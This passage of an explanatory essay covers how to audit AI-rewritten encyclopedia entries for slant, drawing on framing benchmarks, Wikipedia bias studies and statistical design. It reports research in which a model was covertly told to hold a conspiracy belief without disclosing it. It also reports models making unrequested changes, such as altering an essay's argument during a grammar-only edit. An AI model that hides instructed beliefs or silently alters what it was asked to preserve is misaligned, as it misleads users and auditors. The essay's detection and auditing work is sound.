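Planted edits matter because they are the only framing changes for which an auditor knows the right answer. Trained coders may disagree about whether "invested" flatters a power company, but if the auditor replaced "spent" with "invested" and recorded the change, a judge that approves the sentence has missed an edit. Because the record covers only the auditor's changes, a judge that flags slant already in the text will be marked wrong.

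Liu's *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (September 2026) is the closest test to an audit of fact-preserving edits. It examines whether a model can recognise how an article has been framed, and whether it can then undo the framing without changing the facts.

### How the test works

Liu took 60 English news articles of 180 to 260 words and listed 6 to 10 atomic facts for each. A language model, GLM-5.2, rewrote every article nine times, once for each combination of three devices and three strengths, which produced 540 framed versions. The devices were word choice, agency and order, as in three of the dam rewrites. For word choice, GLM-5.2 made two, four or six changes, depending on the strength. For agency, it made one, two or three changes to how the grammar presents the people involved. For order, the changes ranged from a small local move to reorganising the opening and the whole article.

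Half of the versions favour a chosen person or organisation, and half are slanted against one. GLM-5.2 was not allowed to add or remove facts, alter names or figures, or suggest new causes, and it logged every edit. All 540 versions passed a check for these conditions.

Three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, took the test. Each model first read a single article, either a framed version or an original, with a warning that there might be nothing wrong with it. The model reported which device it saw, which way the framing leaned and the evidence. It then received each framed article again with its own report and rewrote the article with as little framing as possible. It never saw the original, the list of facts or the log of edits.

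Liu scored each rewrite for fact preservation, from 0 to 1, by comparing its words and numbers with the original facts. The other score is the share of planted edits that the rewrite undid:

reversal rate = (planted edits that the rewrite reverses) ÷ (all planted edits in the article)

If GLM-5.2 had planted six loaded words and the rewrite reversed three of them, the rate would be 0.5.

### What the models recognised

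The models named both the right device and the right direction in 18.9 per cent of cases. A program that flagged every framed article and picked one of the three devices and one of the two directions at random would be right in 16.7 per cent. Kimi scored 31.2 per cent. DeepSeek and Qwen scored about 13 per cent each, mainly because they reported no framing in most of the framed articles.

| Device | Detection, F1 (DeepSeek / Qwen / Kimi) | Reversal rate (DeepSeek / Qwen / Kimi) |
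|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 0.486 / 0.393 / 0.604 | 0.047 / 0.078 / 0.041 |
| Agency | 0.000 / 0.163 / 0.419 | 0.061 / 0.078 / 0.091 |
| Order | 0.290 / 0.187 / 0.308 | 0.012 / 0.025 / 0.038 |

Loaded words were the easiest edits to detect, while DeepSeek didn't correctly identify any changes of agency. But DeepSeek and Kimi both undid more of the agency edits than of the loaded words.

Kimi recognised framing better, but it also reported framing in 75.4 per cent of the original articles, compared with 25.0 per cent for Qwen and 16.7 per cent for DeepSeek. Liu doesn't give the shares of framed articles that each model flagged for any reason, but they can be calculated from the published scores. DeepSeek correctly passed 50 of the 60 originals and had an F1 of 0.212 for the category "no framing", so it must also have passed about 362 of the 540 framed versions and flagged the other 33 per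 cent or so. The same calculation gives about 37 per cent for Qwen and 81 per cent for Kimi, so Kimi was almost as likely to flag an original as a framed version.

### What they undid

The rewrites kept most of the facts but undid few of the planted framing edits. Fact preservation was between 0.834 and 0.840 for all three models, while the reversal rate was 0.044 for DeepSeek, 0.054 for Kimi and 0.068 for Qwen. The fact score depends on matching words and numbers, so a rewrite may lose points for rephrasing a fact.

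Models rarely reversed the planted edits, even when they had recognised both the device and the direction. In those cases, the rewrites reversed 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1 per cent), compared with 139 of 2,832 (4.9 per cent) in the other cases. DeepSeek, for example, correctly reported that the order of one article favoured its subject, then left the order unchanged. A low reversal rate is less surprising when a model has reported that an article has no framing, because its input for the rewrite includes that report.

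Recognition may not explain why reversal was slightly more common in the recognised cases. Heavier framing was easier both to recognise and to reverse, so the recognised cases probably include more of the heavily framed articles. Even with the heaviest framing, the reversal rate stayed below 9 per cent for every model.

Extended reasoning barely changed the reversal rate. When Liu switched it on for the most heavily framed versions, the rate rose by 0.025 for DeepSeek, fell by 0.021 for Qwen and stayed the same for Kimi. Recognition got worse for all three models, and Kimi's accuracy in identifying the direction of the framing fell by 29 percentage points.

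The poor results for order are especially concerning because models readily put favourable facts first when they have something to promote. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models the facts about 160 invented decisions, each with three facts in favour and three against. They asked for a neutral summary, then one on behalf of an institution with an aim, such as raising enrolment. The models hardly ever dropped unfavourable facts to serve the aim. On a measure calculated like the retention gap, no model shifted by more than about 0.03. But among pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share with the favourable fact first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. Every model's wording also shifted towards the institution's aim, according to a language-model judge.

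### What false alarms do to an audit

Suppose 500 of an encyclopedia's 10,000 entries are slanted. If a detector flags half of the slanted entries and, like DeepSeek, 16.7 per cent of the others, it will flag 250 slanted entries and about 1,587 fair ones, so only 14 per cent of its flags will be correct.

The assumption that it finds half is generous to DeepSeek. With the detection rates that Liu's scores imply, the results are worse:

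| Model | Slanted entries flagged (of 500) | Fair entries flagged (of 9,500) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 165 | 1,587 | 9% |
| Qwen | 185 | 2,375 | 7% |
| Kimi | 405 | 7,163 | 5% |

An auditor who picked entries at random would be right 5 per cent of the time. Using DeepSeek's flags would roughly double that rate and could save some reading, but Kimi's flags would be almost useless. None of these flags would be reliable enough to show that an individual entry is slanted, although they may still reveal a pattern across many entries.

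A detector that finds 250 of the 500 slanted entries can wrongly flag at most 250 of the 9,500 fair ones, or 2.6 per cent, if half of its flags are to be right. Sixty clean articles are too few to show whether a detector meets that standard. DeepSeek wrongly flagged 10 of the 60, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 9 to 28 per cent.

Some of the false alarms may also be correct detections. Liu's clean articles are ordinary news stories with no planted edits, but the journalists who wrote them may have framed the events themselves. The false-alarm rates are therefore upper limits, and an auditor would want experts to read the clean texts too.

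*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) provides a check on this, because trained annotators read all 50 news articles in its test and marked passages that could exploit one of nine mental shortcuts, such as trusting an authority when there is no evidence. The study planted no edits. The six models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, still raised many false alarms. In one article with no marked passages, all six flagged a plain report of a death toll and a sentence that attributed a factual claim to a public health agency. Encyclopedia entries contain many such sentences, so a detector that reacts to the mention of an institution or a disaster could do even worse on them than on news.

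### Does the reversal rate ask too much?

A model can make a text fairer without restoring the original. The six sentences in the reordered dam entry could stand in 720 different orders, and nothing in the entry shows which order was the original. A model might sensibly alternate the good news and the bad, yet get no credit for reversing the planted edit. Liu's instructions don't require the original wording, but the score still depends on what happened to each logged edit, so it may understate how much the models improved the articles.

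Other measures make models look much better. *AutoJourn* (2026) reports "bias reduction" of 82 and 85 per cent for two small models trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus and tested on sentences from that collection and some custom material. Adding a large language model to the better of the two raised the figure to nearly 92 per cent. The outputs also score about 0.96 for overlap with the reference versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. But overlap is a weak test for such small edits. If an editor replaced one biased word in a 20-word sentence, a system that returned the biased sentence unchanged would still score 0.95.

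Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 was asked to neutralise sentences that Wikipedia's editors had corrected for bias, it usually removed the words that the editors had removed. Deleting loaded words from a sentence known to be biased is easier than finding and reversing several edits in a whole article, which probably explains much of the difference from Liu's results.

But GPT-4 also made many changes that the editors had not, despite instructions to change as little as possible. Online workers preferred its versions to the editors' for both fluency and reduced bias, though Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the extra stylistic changes may have influenced that preference. A model used to repair a framing shift can therefore introduce new ones, and readers may still like the result, so an auditor would have to compare the repaired text with the source again.

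Another weakness of counting reversed edits is that it gives trivial and important edits the same weight. In Feroz and Kunst's *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), 179 American Republicans read opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC, and a model had replaced the emotive words in some of them with milder ones. The milder words made no difference to how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or to how willing participants were to consider the view expressed. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself, and conservatives' ratings improved on all three questions.

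Softer wording may matter more in an encyclopedia than in headlines from a channel that conservatives already distrust. Still, a model could score well on Liu's loaded words without changing what readers think. Language models are also poor at predicting which changes matter. When Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models play conservative readers in the first experiment, the simulated readers responded to the milder words, unlike the real ones.

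### Would the result hold for encyclopedia entries?

The articles in Liu's test are short, and the same edits could be much harder to find in a full encyclopedia entry. But the models saw only one version of each article, while an auditor of rewrites usually has the source text as well. Comparing the two should make a change from "spent" to "invested" much easier to find. The test is closer to auditing an entry that a model wrote from scratch.

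A test in *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) suggests that having both versions reduces false alarms. It used the notes that AI assistants store from conversations, which may keep a claim but drop who made it or how certain they were. For example, "someone said Alice was promoted" may become a flat statement that she now has administrator rights. Kwon gave language-model judges both the conversation and the note. Among 44 real notes, 20 of them bad, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30 per cent of the bad notes with no false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50 per cent with one. The judges also had a much narrower question to answer than Liu's models did, which may have helped as much as having the original conversation.

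The same test shows a danger of relying on planted edits. Kwon wrote 46 cases to be difficult for word lists, and Haiku caught 92 per cent of the 26 bad ones, three times its rate on real cases. The samples are small, but edits written for a test may be more obvious than those that occur in practice. GLM-5.2's edits could also be too obvious, in which case Liu's detection rates would overstate how many of the subtler changes made by other models an audit would catch.

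Tuning a detector on planted edits can also make it look better than it is. Kwon added forty terms to a word list to catch a set of hedged and attributed phrases, which raised the share caught from 25 to 92 per cent. The longer list caught 14 per cent of a second set of similar phrases that Kwon wrote afterwards. Anyone who adjusts a prompt or a detector until it finds the planted edits therefore needs new edits for the final score.

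Detection looks better when people made the edits. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that presented disappointing results too positively, along with versions that medical researchers had written without this spin. On average, 22 models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97 per cent of the time.

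Spin of this kind is easier to detect than the framing in Liu's articles, because the abstract itself contains the evidence against it. One abstract concludes that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its rival and that the results slightly favoured it, but the main result shows no significant difference. The pairs also don't keep the facts fixed, since the version of that abstract without spin adds the death rates for both treatments.

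The study nevertheless supports Liu's distinction between recognising and reversing. Yun and colleagues also had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, and the rewrites kept the spin. Three models then rated how beneficial the treatment sounded on a scale from 0 to 10. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than summaries of the versions without spin, and it made little difference which model had written them. Nobody had asked the models to remove the spin, so this shows their default behaviour. Yun and colleagues found that explicit warnings in the prompt could reduce the effect of spin on the models' own judgements.

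None of the three models in Liu's test was the strongest available, so the results don't show how well the best current systems perform. Fettach and De Bie's stronger models were fairly good at identifying which kinds of manipulation an article contained. After ten worked examples, their F1 scores were between 0.64 and 0.69, compared with 0.75 between two human annotators. They were much worse at locating the passages responsible, with a best score of 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators. The models had only a one-line definition of each kind, while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions might narrow the gap. An editor relying on these models would often not know which sentence to change. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), which describes a tool that detects and rewrites biased news, also reports a trade-off between judging whole texts well and editing precise segments.

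Trained detectors can do far better, at least for one kind of planted text. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained small models on thousands of chatbot answers into which other models had inserted advertisements. The best detector found 99.8 per cent of the advertisements in the test set and wrongly flagged only about 10 of 4,316 clean answers. At those rates, 96 per cent of the flags in the imaginary encyclopedia would be correct. When newer models wrote subtler advertisements, the best detector still found almost 99 per cent of them, while a weaker one fell from 93 to 59 per cent.

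An advertisement is easier to find, however, because it adds text and names a product, while a fact-preserving edit may add nothing. It is also easier to undo, because deleting it restores the original answer. In Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a research competition, entrants must detect, locate and remove such insertions. A similar competition for framing would need training data on the same scale, far more than Liu's 540 versions.

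Liu's test also doesn't cover omissions, since every version keeps all the facts. Models are poor at noticing deleted text, so including omissions would probably have lowered the detection rates. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for misleading omissions in news previews, the short texts and pictures that readers see before they open an article. The benchmark pairs each preview with the full article, which is the standard for judging what is missing. It keeps only stories that readers can't interpret properly without context, such as why something happened, and discards simple announcements of dates or places.

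An auditor could build the same kind of test for an encyclopedia by deleting mentions of the budget and the fish from entries like the one on the dam, and logging each deletion. The judge should then see both the source and the rewrite. Some evidence suggests that fuller context helps models resist framing as well as detect it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), four families of models judged the severity and misleadingness of Chinese news headlines differently when only the framing changed. Supplying the article body substantially reduced the effect on severity.

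## How can slant be told apart from style, chance and fair correction?

An auditor who plants an edit has a log of what changed and whom the change favours, but a real rewrite comes without one. If a model changes "relocated" to "moved" in an entry about a dam, the new word may reflect a slant towards the company behind the dam. It may also reflect a general tendency to use short words, a chance choice among synonyms, or a fair correction to a source that was too harsh. Because the edit looks the same in every case, an auditor needs a suitable baseline, and usually a large number of entries, to tell these explanations apart.

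### What to compare a rewrite with

The retention gap depends entirely on the source text as a baseline, but the source may itself be slanted. Suppose the original dam entry had said that Velm Power "invested" double the budget and "moved" the villagers, and a model changed these words to "spent" and "relocated". A comparison with the source would show a shift against the company. That result would be correct, because removing a slant changes the framing just as adding one does. The comparison would show the size and direction of the shift, but not whether the source needed correcting.

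To tell slant from fair correction, an auditor can use a written norm such as Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV). Its due weight rule is that each view should get space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity with editors or the public. Giving views equal space can misrepresent the evidence. If nine of the ten engineers who inspected a dam think its repaired wall is safe, an entry that gives each side one paragraph will make the experts seem evenly divided, even though every sentence is true. An auditor who only counted favourable and unfavourable sentences would call that entry balanced.

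Due weight depends on someone's judgement of which sources are reliable. If 12 of 20 published accounts of the dam are critical, criticism should take up about 60 per cent of the entry. If the auditor rejects six of the critical accounts as unreliable, the figure falls to 6 out of 14, or 43 per cent.

People who accept the norm may also disagree about what it requires. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a November 2025 dispute over Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" entry, which stated as fact that Israel was carrying out a genocide. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, said the entry fell short of the site's neutrality standards and suggested saying that governments, charities and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide. Other editors, who had spent a lot of time weighing the evidence, told him to argue from sources like anyone else.

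A neutrality norm can also favour the encyclopedia it comes from. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave their language-model judges a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's NPOV policy, then repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of entries without the definition. The judges gave the same rating in 86 per cent of cases and rarely switched between favourable and unfavourable, which suggests that the definition had little effect. But the judges may have learned a similar idea of neutrality in training, so removing the definition may not remove the norm.

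In a swap test, an auditor changes only who a text is about and checks whether the model treats both subjects alike. The auditor doesn't need to know what the ideal text would be. For example, a model could rewrite the dam entry once with Velm Power as the operator and once with an environmental charity. If the model keeps writing that the charity "invested" and the company "spent" when the auditor repeats the test, the facts can't explain the difference.

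However, a model that flattered every operator would pass this test. Swapping names also works less well for real people than for invented companies, because the model may recognise them from other details. Researchers often compare similar real subjects instead, such as senators from opposing parties. A real difference between the subjects can then look like slant.

The last option is to use a measure from outside the texts. Koch and Posztos use DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress on a left–right scale by their votes. Vlahos and colleagues use V-Party, a dataset in which experts rate political parties on matters such as immigration, LGBT equality and economic policy. They avoided ideology scores from language models because a model's bias could then affect both those scores and the neutrality ratings.

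These measures show where a politician stands, but not how a fair biography would describe that position. Voting scores are missing for 592 of the 1,614 politicians in Koch and Posztos's study. V-Party rates parties, so a minister who disagrees with the party line still gets the party's scores.

### The dispute over Wikipedia

Any audit that uses Wikipedia as the source text depends on how neutral Wikipedia is. Complaints of bias can't settle this, since partisans on both sides tend to see the same text as hostile. Researchers have tried to measure Wikipedia's neutrality against different baselines.

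In *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2012) measured the slant of about 28,000 articles on American politics from their use of partisan phrases. In Wikipedia's earliest years, these articles leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over the following decade. It shrank mainly because new articles with the opposite slant moved the average towards the middle. Most articles started with a slant, and revision changed it only mildly.

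Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles with *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same topics, all from June 2012. Pairing the articles cancelled out anything that affected both equally, so the researchers didn't need to know the truth about each topic. They found that both encyclopedias leaned Democratic, Wikipedia slightly more so. Wikipedia's articles were also more biased, meaning further from zero slant in either direction.

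The result depended on article length. The Wikipedia articles averaged 4,113 words and the *Britannica* articles 1,778, so Wikipedia had more room for partisan phrases. Measured per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than *Britannica*. Someone who reads both articles in full will usually see more partisan phrases in Wikipedia, but not in passages of equal length.

Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased. Doubling the revisions was associated with a fall in bias of 0.01, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of 0.02. An article that doubled in length would therefore need about four times as many revisions to keep the same level of bias. The average article had 1,924 revisions, which they say was not enough to remove its bias. The weak association fits their earlier finding that most articles keep their initial slant.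 Editors choose which articles to revise, so the comparison doesn't prove that the revisions caused the difference.

The researchers also checked whether the results came from phrases with no natural alternative, such as "Saddam Hussein". A copy editor found alternative wordings for 638 of the 1,000 phrases, and the results held when they used only those 638.

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, uses a different baseline, equal treatment of left and right. It covers 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled the sentiment towards each term in up to 200 Wikipedia paragraphs as positive, neutral or negative. Rozado found a "mild to moderate" tendency to associate right-leaning public figures with more negative sentiment than left-leaning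 ones. The tendency appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for the leaders of Western countries, but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, reviewed the report for *The Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. He praised Rozado for taking most of the names from existing lists, which prevents cherry-picking, and for publishing the data. He objected mainly to the baseline, because NPOV requires an article to reflect its sources in proportion. If reliable sources describe one party's politicians more negatively, a faithful encyclopedia will too. Bayer compared this with Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a prize for mathematicians. The list is 97 per cent male because of an imbalance in mathematics, not because of the editors.

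Bayer also points out that eight of the ten groups of people and organisations are American, so the report mostly applies a national standard to an international encyclopedia. If Republicans in Congress have moved further from the centre than Democrats, as some political scientists argue, that shift could also explain some of the negative sentiment. Much besides party affects the scores. Among the leaders of Western countries, Tony Abbott had the most negative average and Scott Morrison was roughly tied for the most positive, although both led Australia's Liberal Party.

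The labels are another weak point. Rozado checked that the model gave sensible results for obvious cases, such as Nelson Mandela and Joseph Goebbels, but did not compare its labels with human ones. In the published data, the model labelled as negative a paragraph saying that a trade union had often clashed with the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank. The paragraph reports a conflict but doesn't obviously criticise the institute. Rozado considered a related possibility, that right-wing figures speak more negatively and Wikipedia merely reports it. He had told the model to label only how the text treated the named person, but the Yankee Institute example suggests that the model didn't always follow this instruction.

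Bayer's defence assumes that Wikipedia chooses its reliable sources fairly, and he acknowledges that conservatives may dispute this. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, objects to the current neutrality policy. In his 2002 draft of the policy, he wrote that an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate" that any side of a dispute is correct. The present policy instead requires articles to represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so an article can present a widely held view as the mainstream one. A text can satisfy one rule and break the other, and no measurement can show which rule is better.

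The evidence indicates that Wikipedia's coverage of American politics leans modestly left, at least by American standards, but it doesn't show how much of that lean is unfair. If a rewrite moves one of these entries to the right, an auditor should therefore report the shift without assuming that it is a distortion or a correction.

### From single entries to a pattern

Whatever the baseline, a single entry rarely provides enough evidence of slant. A consistent slant may still show up across many entries, because random changes tend to cancel out. The auditor scores both versions of each entry, subtracts the source's score from the rewrite's, and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance.

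Subtracting within pairs removes much of the variation between topics. Suppose the slant scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.4 among both the sources and the rewrites, with a correlation of 0.875 between the two versions of an entry. The standard deviation of the differences is

√(0.4² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.875 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.2

Pairing also helps correct for a judge's general strictness. In Vlahos and colleagues' study, Claude rated 25 per cent of entries neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9 per cent neutral. If Claude is equally strict with both versions, its strictness doesn't affect the difference between their ratings. But a judge that rates almost everything neutral will report few differences, so the auditor may underestimate the gap.

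The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d]²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and d is the true average shift. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, meaning that a test finds a shift in 5 per cent of cases when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. If s is 0.2 and d is 0.02, then n is (2.8 × 10)², or 784.

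| True average shift | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 3,136 |

If the differences follow a bell curve and the true shift is 0.02, only 54 per cent of entries move in the slanted direction and the rest move the other way. Anyone reading a few of them would see nothing unusual. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 6,272 sources and as many unrelated rewrites to detect the same shift.

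With enough entries, however, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. If s is still 0.2, an average shift of 0.002 across 98,000 entries would easily pass the test. Auditors should therefore report the size of a shift as well as its significance. For example, Rozado found a borderline-significant difference between British parties but did not count it as evidence of slant because it was negligible.

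### Related entries and repeated tests

The formula assumes that each pair provides separate evidence. But entries on Velm Power, its chairman and its dam may all draw on the same sources, and a model that favours the company would probably favour it in all three. The usual solution is to cluster the errors by subject, which means calculating the uncertainty as if related entries came in groups. If 784 entries cover 196 subjects, with four entries each, and the differences within a subject correlate at 0.5, they provide as much evidence as

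784 ÷ [1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 314

independent entries. The auditor would need 1,960 entries to have the original chance of detecting the shift.

Vlahos and colleagues clustered the standard errors by politician, because four judges had rated the entries on each of their 1,394 politicians. The same problem can arise when one person appears under more than one name. Rozado's charts show each member of Congress under two terms, such as "Bernie Sanders" and "Senator Sanders". Treating these as separate people in a test would make the sample look larger than it is.

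Testing many topics produces chance findings, just as checking many words does. If an auditor tests 20 independent topics at the 5 per cent level and none is slanted, the chance of at least one false finding is 64 per cent. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25 per cent. This makes small slants harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few important topics in advance.

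Greenstein and Zhu compared the slant of Wikipedia and *Britannica* in 23 topic categories and found a significant difference in four. Wikipedia leaned more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about one such result, so most of the four differences are probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance.

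### Separating slant from a model's style

A consistent shift may come from a model's general style rather than from an instruction to favour someone. The model may write longer entries, use warmer adjectives or turn active sentences into passive ones, whatever the subject.

The auditor can control for length by including it in the statistical analysis, by measuring slant per word, or by comparing only versions of similar length. Koch and Posztos repeated their analysis on the third of biography pairs in which the Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions were closest in length, and the main result held. But controlling for length can hide slant that comes from the added text. If a model adds three paragraphs of praise to an entry, a measure of praise per word may barely change.

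To control for other habits, the auditor can give a model the same source text and ask only for a paraphrase. Suppose the rewrites under audit favour companies by 0.05 on average, and paraphrases by the same model favour them by 0.03. The model's ordinary habits don't explain the remaining 0.02, which could come from the encyclopedia's instructions or from differences between the two tasks, such as permission to add material. The control prompt should therefore match the real one as closely as possible except in its editorial aims, though an outside auditor may not know the real prompt.

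If the model is slanted, its paraphrases will be too, and subtracting their shift will hide the slant. In the example, the 0.03 is still a shift towards companies, and the text people read has shifted by the full 0.05. An auditor should therefore report both figures and repeat the control with a model from another company. If that model's paraphrases show no shift, the 0.03 is specific to the first model. If they show the same shift, the slant may be common to many models. Koch and Posztos had no such control, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether other models would write politicians' biographies as Grokipedia's does.

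The reference group was all 98,013 biographies that could be matched between the two encyclopedias. Grokipedia's versions scored only 0.002 further to the right on average, so its general style can't easily explain the much larger shift in biographies of Republicans. But most people in the group are not American politicians, so a stylistic habit that affects only political writing would hardly change this average.

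Running the same prompt several times on each source text shows how much the wording varies by chance. If one run produces "invested" and the next "spent", the choice of word in a single rewrite is weak evidence of slant.

### Testing whether a model has changed

An encyclopedia's owner can change a model's instructions without telling readers. Kröger and Barkett (*Don't Change My View*, 2025) test for such changes by comparing a model's answers on two dates. They adapted a method for checking whether two chatbots use the same system prompt, the instructions that a provider gives a model before the user's message.

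The auditor asks the model the same questions several times on each date, turns every answer into an embedding, and averages the embeddings for each date. The cosine similarity between the two averages is hard to interpret by itself, because even 0.98 could reflect either a real change or random variation. A program therefore pools the answers to each question from both dates, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the similarity, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a similarity as low as the real one, the program reports a change.

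Kröger and Barkett tested this on four models by adding religious or political beliefs to their system prompts. In one experiment, they instructed the model to believe a particular conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and then asked it about politics in general. Across all experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. All 37 detections for Grok 4 involved the same altered prompt, so those results are less informative than they look.

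An auditor could apply the method to an encyclopedia by giving its model the same source texts every month and comparing the rewrites. But a detected change may not be a slant. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger the test. An instruction to write shorter sentences could trigger it too. Like other similarity scores, the result doesn't show which way the rewrites shifted. The test would also miss a slant that was there from the start and never changed.

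Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who checked 20 topics every month at the 5 per cent level would expect about 12 a year even if the model never changed. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem but do not test a correction for it.

### What averages hide

An average of zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions. Conversable Economist's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2012) quotes Greenstein and Zhu's conclusion that Wikipedia's political articles had come close to the middle on average, partly because recent articles far outnumbered older ones. An older article may still lean as much as it did at the start, so the average is little help to someone who reads only that article.

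Koch and Posztos found that Democratic politicians' biographies shifted by an average of only 0.001 between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, but those of the most liberal Democrats had moved left and those of more moderate ones had moved right. The score can also stay the same when the text changes, because it is the difference between the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. In the Democrats' biographies, both probabilities rose by almost the same amount, so the score barely changed even though the text sounded more partisan in both directions.

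One remedy is to average the sizes of the shifts and ignore their direction, as Greenstein and Zhu do with their measure of bias. But random variation also raises this average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and there is no slant, their average size is still about 0.16. The auditor therefore has to compare the average size of the shifts with that for control rewrites. Averaging the signed shifts separately for groups chosen in advance, such as liberal and moderate Democrats, also shows which way each group moved.

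Slant confined to a few entries is harder to find. Suppose a model rewrites 10,000 entries and shifts 50 of them, all about its owner's businesses, by 0.4 each. The average shift across the encyclopedia is 0.002, which is well within the range of chance if the shifts otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.2. An auditor who thought to test those 50 entries separately would find the slant, since their average shift would be about 14 times its standard error.

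An auditor who didn't know where to look could read the entries with the largest shifts. About 25 of the 50 slanted entries would have shifts above 0.4, but about 226 of the others would too, by chance. Nine in ten of the entries the auditor read would therefore be false alarms.

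## How often do models shift framing when nobody asks them to?

Models change the framing of a text even when nobody tells them to favour a side, so an auditor needs to know how large a shift to expect by default. Control rewrites can measure this for one model and one set of entries. Researchers have measured it more widely by asking models only to edit, paraphrase, summarise or neutralise essays, scientific findings, medical reports and news. The share of outputs with a shift ranges from a few per cent to 75 per cent, depending mostly on the task and on what counts as a shift. Most of the shifts come from general habits, such as sounding more confident, that affect texts on any subject. Slant towards a side is harder to establish, partly because a habit applied equally to both sides can still affect one more than the other.

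### Light edits that change the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. The students' own revisions show roughly how the essays would have changed without a model.

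To compare the revisions, the researchers turned each draft into an embedding and plotted it on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. All three models' revisions moved them further and in the same direction, into a part of the map that contained no human essays. Completing and expanding the essays caused the largest shifts, but minimal edits and grammar corrections also moved them considerably.

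The examples matter more than the embedding map, which can't show whether a model changed the argument or only made the prose more formal. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, dropping the "perhaps". In a general edit of another essay, GPT-5-mini reduced a list of four objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect, and called further investment "the responsible course". Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but support this with examples rather than a count.

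Some of the experts' comments asked for changes to claims and evidence, so a model told to correct only the grammar received conflicting requests. The comments are unlikely to be the main cause of the result, though, because the models changed emotional language even more when given no comments.

When asked for general edits, the models used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives than the original drafts and 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns. When asked for minimal edits, they still used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives. The students' revisions typically changed these counts by less than 5 per cent. The models also used 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative ones. Because both kinds of word became more common, the edits seem to reflect a more emotional style rather than a preference for one side.

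The edited essays tended to support self-driving cars. But every essay was on that subject, so the experiment can't show whether the models favour self-driving cars, new technology in general or just optimistic endings.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people without one. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

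### From "may" to "is"

Scientists and doctors use words such as "may" and "suggests" to show how strong their evidence is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve this. In one of their examples, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A paraphrase by the model Qwen3 presented the disease as the cause. They call such changes certainty distortion, and measure how common it is:

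certainty distortion = (rewrites that express more or less certainty than their source) ÷ (all rewrites)

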